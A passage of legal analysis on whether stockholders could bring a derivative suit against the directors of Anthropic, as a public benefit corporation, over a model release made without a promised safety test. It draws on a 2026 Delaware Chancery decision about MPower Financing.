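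The narrower measure gives a similar comparison. Anthropic was valued at $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of public trading (Bhuiyan, 2026), and 2% of that is $26 billion. At the next day's closing price of $88.91, a group could reach $2 million with about 22,500 shares. A foundation, a few wealthy employees or a small pension fund could afford that.

A stockholder who sues on the company's behalf must normally have owned shares when the directors made the decision being challenged, so a foundation that buys stock after reading about a dangerous release may be too late to sue.

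The trustees probably cannot bring this kind of suit, because their one share is far less than 2% of the company and has no market value. They can remove four directors, which is more useful to them than suing.

Winning is much harder than qualifying to sue. In *Drakes Landing Associates v. Tilden Park Capital Management*, which the Court of Chancery decided on 29 July 2026, stockholders challenged a deal at MPower Financing, a public benefit corporation that lends to international students. When MPower was short of cash in early 2025, two of its lenders, Tilden Park and King Street, offered more financing in return for a right to convert debt into shares at $2.25 each, far below the price in its 2021 funding round. The two lenders already held $108.9 million of MPower's debt and about a quarter of its common stock. Full conversion would give them 85% of the company.

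A committee of independent directors approved the deal without a stockholder vote. Stockholders sued, claiming that its financial adviser had not seriously looked for alternatives and that directors linked to Tilden Park had influenced it. The court dismissed the case before trial and did not allow the stockholders to file it again.

Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains why. Section 365(b) protects directors who balance the three interests if their decision meets three conditions:

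- They were informed.
- They had no personal interest in the decision.
- The decision was not so bad that nobody of ordinary, sound judgment would approve it.

The stockholders had to state facts suggesting that the directors failed at least one of these conditions. They conceded that the committee's members were independent, and they did not argue that the deal was one-sided enough to fail the last condition. They discussed only the search for a better price when addressing whether the committee was informed, and did not mention MPower's public benefit or the people its conduct affected, such as its student borrowers. They later argued that the committee had not done any balancing, but the judge found the argument too late and unsupported by facts.

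The court also held that directors of a public benefit corporation do not have to get the highest price when they sell control of it, although directors of an ordinary company generally do. This helps a board that wants to refuse a high bid for the sake of the company's mission. The court left open whether judges should examine such sales more closely than other board decisions.

Suppose a foundation with $2 million of stock sues Anthropic's directors for approving a model without the promised safety test. To avoid the MPower stockholders' mistake, it would put detailed facts about safety in its complaint, but it might then make the opposite mistake and cover only safety. According to Morrison Foerster, the complaint must show that the directors unreasonably failed to inform themselves about all three interests. Read literally, that requirement would protect directors who studied their revenue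 forecasts for weeks and never opened the safety report. A later judge may not go that far, because the MPower complaint covered only one interest and the court did not have to decide what happens when directors plainly ignore another. Until a court settles the point, the foundation should also include any facts suggesting that the board misjudged the costs to stockholders, such as the risk of lawsuits or a ban after an accident.

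Its other arguments are weaker. It could point out that some directors own stock that rose after the release, but under Delaware law owning stock does not by itself create a conflict of interest in these cases. It would also be hard to show that no sensible person would approve a profitable release.

If the foundation found board papers showing that nobody was told about the missing test, its suit would have a real chance of surviving a motion to dismiss. The company would also be a party, unlike in a suit against the trustees, so a judge could order it to delay a release. But directors who read the safety report, discussed it for an hour and released the model anyway would very probably win.
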